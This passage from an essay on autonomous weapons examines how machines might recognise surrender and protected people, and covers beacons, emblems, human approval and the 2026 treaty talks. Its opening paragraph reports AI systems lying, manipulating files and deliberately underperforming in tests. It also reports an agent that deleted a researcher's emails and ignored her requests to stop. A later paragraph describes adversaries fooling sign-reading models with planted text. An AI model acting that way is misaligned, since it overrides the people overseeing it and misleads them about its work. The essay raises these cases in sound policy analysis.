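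Nobody has published an experiment of this kind with a weapon, though language models did exploit flawed scoring in the grid games mentioned earlier. CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), by Paul Scharre, reports that AI systems in test settings have lied, manipulated files and deliberately underperformed. It also describes an agent that deleted a Meta safety researcher's emails and ignored her requests to stop. Afterwards it told her, "you're right to be upset." One incident involving email cannot show how often a military agent would exceed its orders. But it illustrates why an agent's ability to explain a limit afterwards is weak evidence that it will keep to the limit at the time.

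### The optimists' case

An optimist could reply that most of the failures in the earlier examples come from an older kind of software. A recogniser that learns only from labels has no way to represent the difference between a soldier's lorry and a farmer's. A large general model begins with much of what the lieutenant at the bridge knows. It could read the cardboard sign, or infer that people bending over in a hayfield are probably cutting grass. A developer could instruct it in plain words to spare anyone trying to surrender, without first collecting footage of every way people do so. The objective would be much less underspecified, because far fewer goals fit both that instruction and what the model has learned about what people mean by it.

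Li and colleagues' scores support part of this. Compliance ranged from 31% for the weakest model to 92% for the strongest, and they report that violations fell further when models reasoned step by step before answering. If most violations come from failing to notice a constraint, better models should avoid many of them. Small models also tend to improve over time, so the poor results from models run on a laptop may be the most temporary obstacle.

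This case is strongest when a person gives a clear sign that nobody put on a list, which is the situation the ethical governor and minimally-just AI could not handle. A developer who ignored general models and kept adding gestures to a database would be making a mistake.

However, the enemy can exploit a model that reads signs. A model that stops for a written surrender might also stop for "school bus" painted on the roof of an ammunition lorry. CNAS warns that enemies can plant false information in the surroundings for AI systems to find, "like cognitive land mines". A painted roof can fool human soldiers too, but they don't all fall for the same wording, whereas a thousand copies of one model might.

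General understanding also cannot reveal what is under the farmer's canvas, though a good model might identify a recording of the lorry being loaded as evidence that would settle the question. The army would benefit from this only if it gave the weapon access to such a recording or allowed it to leave the lorry alone.

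## Markers, limits and human approval

Arkin's governor and the large language models are both attempts to give a weapon more of the lieutenant's knowledge. An army could instead keep a simple objective, such as "destroy armoured vehicles", and change the conditions in which the weapon operates. Protected people could carry a marker that the weapon can read. The army could also restrict what the weapon targets, where and for how long, or require an officer to approve its strikes.

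### Surrender beacons

If machines cannot recognise an intention to surrender, soldiers might have to signal it in a form that machines can read. Sparrow considers a rule under which every military unit would carry a beacon that transmits an internationally agreed signal on an agreed frequency. A unit that wanted to surrender would switch on its beacon, so the weapon would not have to interpret a gesture.

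He finds this plausible for aircraft, ships and armoured units. He finds it harder to imagine every infantry unit carrying a beacon, let alone every soldier, and he thinks it wildly implausible that militias and insurgents would have them. An unconscious soldier could not switch on a beacon. Horbatenko alleges that Russia's army shoots its own men for surrendering, and an army that does so is unlikely to issue them with beacons.

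Beacons would also be of little use unless they replaced the older signs of surrender. Suppose 70 of every 100 surrendering soldiers have a working beacon and the other 30 raise their hands. If the weapon must also treat raised hands as surrender, it still needs the recogniser that the beacon was supposed to make unnecessary. If it may ignore raised hands, those 30 soldiers lose a protection they have now.

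Sparrow calls the second policy disastrous for anyone whose beacon is lost or broken, but he thinks people could reasonably defend it. No policy can guarantee that every attempt to surrender succeeds, so designers who make their weapons respect the beacons may have met their obligations. However, the weapon would attack people whose surrender was obvious to any human observer, which comes close to denying quarter. This objection seems stronger, because Article 41 protects anyone the attacker should recognise as surrendering, and raised hands would be as clear a sign of surrender as they were before beacons.

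### A protective emblem for machines

Sparrow adds that beacons might also protect hospital ships and civilian buildings. In *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023), Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, most of whom work at the German armed forces' university in Hamburg, worked out a version of this idea for medical units.

A painted red cross shows up only in visible light. In *A next-generation protective emblem*, the journal version of their proposal, Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2024) show two British FV434 armoured vehicles, one used by engineers and the other by medics, that differ only in their small painted emblems. They also describe the SMArt 155, an artillery shell that searches for targets within about 150 metres and attacks without an operator's confirmation. To be attacked, an object has to meet two of three criteria concerning its shape, material and temperature. A painted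 cross would presumably affect none of them.

Hinck and colleagues distinguish active protection, in which the protected party transmits a signal, from passive protection, in which the attacking weapon has to recognise a flag, an injury or a gesture in its own images. Passive protection therefore depends on the weapon being able to tell a wounded man from a soldier waiting in ambush.

Active protection is easiest for a fixed site such as a hospital, and would work like this:

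1. The hospital transmits a radar signal.
2. The weapon picks up the signal and uses it, together with its own GPS position, to locate the transmitter.
3. It asks a database whether anyone has registered a protected site there.
4. It sends a radio query to the hospital, where an electronic tag replies with an identification code.
5. If everything matches, the weapon breaks off its attack and leaves the protected zone.

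Additional Protocol I already allows medical units to identify themselves by light, radio or radar. Requiring the weapon itself to respond would be new. In 2015 American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people, although American forces had received its GPS coordinates. A check by the weapon in its last seconds of flight would not depend on whether the coordinates had reached the right officer. But a weapon that has lost its data link cannot query a database, and walls or other radio signals can block a radio tag's reply. Hinck and colleagues suggest referring unclear cases to a person, but a weapon without a data link may be unable to reach that person.

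Authentication means checking that a signal comes from its stated sender. Without it, an army could copy a hospital's signal and transmit it from an ammunition depot. In one common scheme, the weapon sends a random number, the tag combines it with a secret key to produce an answer, and the weapon checks that answer. A recording of an old answer is useless because the number changes each time. An organization that both sides trust would have to issue the keys and cancel stolen ones. A correct answer would prove only that the right tag had replied, and would not show whether soldiers had moved into the hospital.

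An army also cannot keep the marker secret from its enemy, because the enemy's weapons must read it. Ukrainian medics who cover their red crosses are unlikely to want to carry a transmitter. A tag that transmits only when queried reveals less than a constant radar signal, but the enemy can query it too.

Most of the people left without a marker are also the hardest for a recogniser to identify. Hinck and colleagues accept that mobile medics and wounded or surrendering soldiers cannot carry the radar transmitter. For these people, they suggest reversing the system by putting tags on all hand-held weapons and treating anyone without a tag as protected. A soldier who threw away his rifle and walked off would then be protected without signalling anything, and so would a labourer in an army-surplus jacket.

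That is an attractive default, but it requires manufacturers everywhere to fit the tags and armies to add them to every existing rifle. The tags would also help the enemy find an army's troops, and an army that secretly removed them would make its soldiers immune to the enemy's autonomous weapons. An unconscious man lying on his rifle would still have a tag beside him. Hinck and colleagues think software might learn to tell injured soldiers from active ones by how their tags move, but a sleeping soldier's tag would not move either.

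### Restricting targets and munitions

John Canning, an early and influential voice in the American debate, wanted to restrict what autonomous weapons attack or what they fire. Sparrow examines several such restrictions:

| Restriction | How it might protect people who surrender | Sparrow's objection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack only unmanned machines | There is nobody inside to surrender | Armies would have little reason to build such a weapon |
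| Attack only units that are firing | A unit that is firing has not surrendered | Troops would stop firing whenever the weapon came near |
| Attack equipment and not people | A strike is less likely to kill | Hitting a gun can still kill its crew |
| Carry only "non-lethal" munitions | A strike is less likely to kill | Rubber bullets and gas sometimes kill |

Canning imagined machines that would cut up rifles with diamond-tipped saws. Sparrow doubts that this is practical, and argues that people who have surrendered have a right not to be attacked, even with weapons that seldom kill. Attacking only units that fire has an unplanned benefit, because enemy artillery might stop firing while a drone circles overhead. But under this rule the drone could not attack a column moving into position.

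Among the workarounds, Sparrow is most hopeful about confining autonomous weapons to kinds of warfare where surrender is easy to recognise or rarely arises. The American CAPTOR mine, for example, releases a torpedo only at submerged submarines, so it would rarely hit one that had surrendered. Warships use flags and lights that machines can already read fairly well. This approach suits settings where signatures are most reliable, but it doesn't help a brigade fighting infantry in a town.

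### Who answers for a surrender after launch?

On Sparrow's tight leash, the officer who launches the weapon has seen that nobody is signalling surrender, and she can answer for that check during the few minutes of flight. On a long leash she cannot make the check, so it is left to a machine that, by assumption, cannot make it reliably.

Someone could reply that she answers for the risk instead. If she has estimated that the weapon is very unlikely to hit anyone who has surrendered, she may launch it and accept responsibility for whatever happens. Sparrow takes this seriously but points out an awkward consequence. If the system is a weapon, launching it is an attack, and it seems most natural to call this an attack on every unit the weapon might strike. Let n be the number of those units and s the chance that any one of them has surrendered. If the units surrender independently, the chance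 that at least one has surrendered is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

With s = 0.01, this probability is 1% for one unit and 63% for 100 units. An officer who launches the weapon against 100 units has therefore probably attacked at least one that had surrendered, even if the weapon never goes near it.

She could avoid this conclusion by regarding the system as a platform, like a crewed aircraft, that makes its own attacks. But then no person makes those attacks, and nobody can fairly be held responsible for them. Critics of autonomous weapons call this a responsibility gap and consider it a reason to reject the weapons. Sparrow observes that anyone who wants to use unreliable weapons with little supervision needs this gap. The ICRC closes it by treating every strike as an attack by the user, but that makes her responsible for strikes on people she has never seen.

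Mines have raised the same problem for more than a century. A Hague convention of 1907 prohibits free-floating contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour, which in effect limits how long they can operate without human control. But anti-tank mines remain lawful, even though they can wait for months and cannot recognise surrender. The law on mines therefore gives precedents to both defenders and critics of weapons that operate for long periods without human control.

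### The Red Cross's proposed prohibitions

The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon outright:

- **Unpredictable weapons**, whose effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC expects this to include weapons that incorporate machine learning, as well as some swarms.
- **Weapons that target people directly**, whether by design or in the way an army uses them.

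The treaty would restrict all the other weapons. They could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. It would also limit how long they operate, how large an area they cover and how many strikes they make. A person would have to supervise each weapon and be able to switch it off in time. Where that is not feasible, the weapon would have to destroy or disable itself.

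These limits would prevent many of the errors in the lorry examples, even with the same recogniser. Where there are no civilian vehicles, the share of wrong attacks, K / (K + M), falls to zero. The drone on the six-hour road patrol would hit 3.9 civilian lorries on average. A cap of four strikes would stop it after two hours, when it would have hit 0.2 on average, and the officer could look at the road again before sending another drone.

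The ICRC does not think limits are enough for weapons that target people. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using one would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. It also cites the history of anti-personnel mines. States tried restrictions in 1980 and again in 1996, including fences, monitoring and limits on how long the mines stayed active, before most agreed to ban them in 1997. States banned blinding lasers before any army had fielded them, and the ICRC considers early bans of this kind the most successful.

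The proposed ban would leave part of the surrender problem unsolved. A tank is military by nature, so the treaty would let an autonomous weapon attack one, even though its crew might be standing beside it with their hands raised. The crew would have to rely on whoever was supervising the weapon.

### Would the limits cost lives?

Wood's attack on the command centre suggests that they could, since he expected the drone to kill fewer civilians than the bomb. The ICRC's treaty would forbid the drone, because it targets people and because civilians are present, but would leave the bomb lawful if the attack was proportionate. Arkin's argument for a human-level standard supports the same conclusion, because a permanent ban would still apply if machines came to recognise protected people better than soldiers do.

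In The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*, the ICRC's Cordula Droege says the aim is to set red lines, not to ban every autonomous weapon. The army in Wood's example could still send a piloted drone, which might spare more people than either of his two options. The ICRC also argues that choosing an autonomous weapon cannot excuse an army from taking precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon. But if the enemy is jamming the radio link and the building is too well defended for soldiers to enter, the bomb may be the only weapon left, and the ban would then lead to more deaths.

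How often this would happen depends on the error rates of both soldiers and machines, which outsiders mostly do not know. A ban on targeting people is crude and will sometimes be wrong, as the ceiling of ten deaths was, but it is the safer rule at present because a commander can follow it without knowing those rates. The case for an exception would be much stronger if an army could show that its weapon did better than its soldiers in independent trials with people surrendering, fleeing and lying wounded.

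### What an approving officer has to see

If an officer must approve every strike, the weapon only proposes targets. Her approval is a useful check only if she has information or judgement the machine lacks. At the bridge, she would need a live picture wide enough to include the bus, some footage from before the tanks arrived, and the positions of friendly troops in captured tanks. For the farmer's lorry, she would need a recording of it being loaded.

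The officer also needs time to check each target. If 20 drones each propose three targets an hour, she has one minute for each. If a proper check takes four minutes, the army needs four officers or far fewer proposals. Otherwise she will have little choice but to trust the label.

If an army asks for approval only in doubtful cases, which might save time, it relies on the software to identify them. Sparrow makes this objection about surrender, since a weapon that wrongly classifies a man as not surrendering would not request approval. In an invented example, drones propose 1,000 strikes, of which 100 are mistakes, and the software marks 60 of the mistakes "doubtful" and 40 "clear". An officer who sees only the doubtful cases and catches nine in ten of the mistakes among them stops 54, and 46 go ahead. Even if she caught all 60, the other 40 would go ahead.

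Sending her every case may help less than expected. If she trusts the software and catches only three in ten of the mistakes marked "clear", she stops 12 more, and 34 still go ahead. An overconfident program like the one the Air Force tested would mark most of its mistakes "clear". She could judge each picture before seeing the score, or a second team could argue against each strike, as the inspector general recommended after the Kabul attack. Both take time, and neither helps if the sensor missed the decisive fact, such as the logos on the aid workers' cars.

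### When the link fails

Approval also requires a working connection. Sparrow points out that armies want autonomous weapons largely because they can operate without communications and decide faster than people, so requiring approval gives up much of their value. If jamming cuts the link during a mission, the weapon can do one of three things:

- It can abandon the mission. This is the safest choice for protected people, but it lets the enemy defeat the weapon with a jammer.
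- It can attack only a target that the officer has already approved. This puts it on a tight leash, provided that it strikes soon. A crew that was fighting when she approved the strike may have surrendered twenty minutes later.
- It can choose targets for itself. Human approval then protects people only until someone starts jamming, and soldiers who try to surrender may die because of their own side's jammer.

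Attacking only approved targets seems the best compromise when the target is a tank or a radar that the weapon can reach within a few minutes. Abandoning the mission is easier to justify when the targets are people on foot, because they can surrender in a second.

American policy does not require a person to approve each strike. The January 2023 version of the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They can exercise that judgement before launch, when they decide where, when and against what to use the weapon. The weapon must complete its engagements within a time and an area that match what the commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or seek further input from the operator. The directive therefore treats the commander's intent mainly as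 limits on the mission, and does not require the weapon to understand it.

The directive also requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, with exceptions such as supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. The directive does not ban weapons that target people, and the department can rewrite it without asking any other country.

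### The 2026 treaty talks

Campaigners hoped that the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, held in Geneva in November 2026, would start negotiations on rules that no state could rewrite alone. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the convention's expert group had agreed in September on elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether it would be legally binding. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Brazil and six other countries also proposed negotiations.

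They did not get that mandate. Early on 21 November, after five days of talks, the conference gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the group will also recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC called the decision a missed opportunity, and noted that in a General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had supported negotiations.

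Reports differ on how much the conference achieved. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) describes the outcome as the start of formal negotiations, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* calls it a softened agreement to extend discussions. ABC Color names Russia, the United States and Israel as the main opponents of binding rules. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of the three could also block a binding protocol in 2028.
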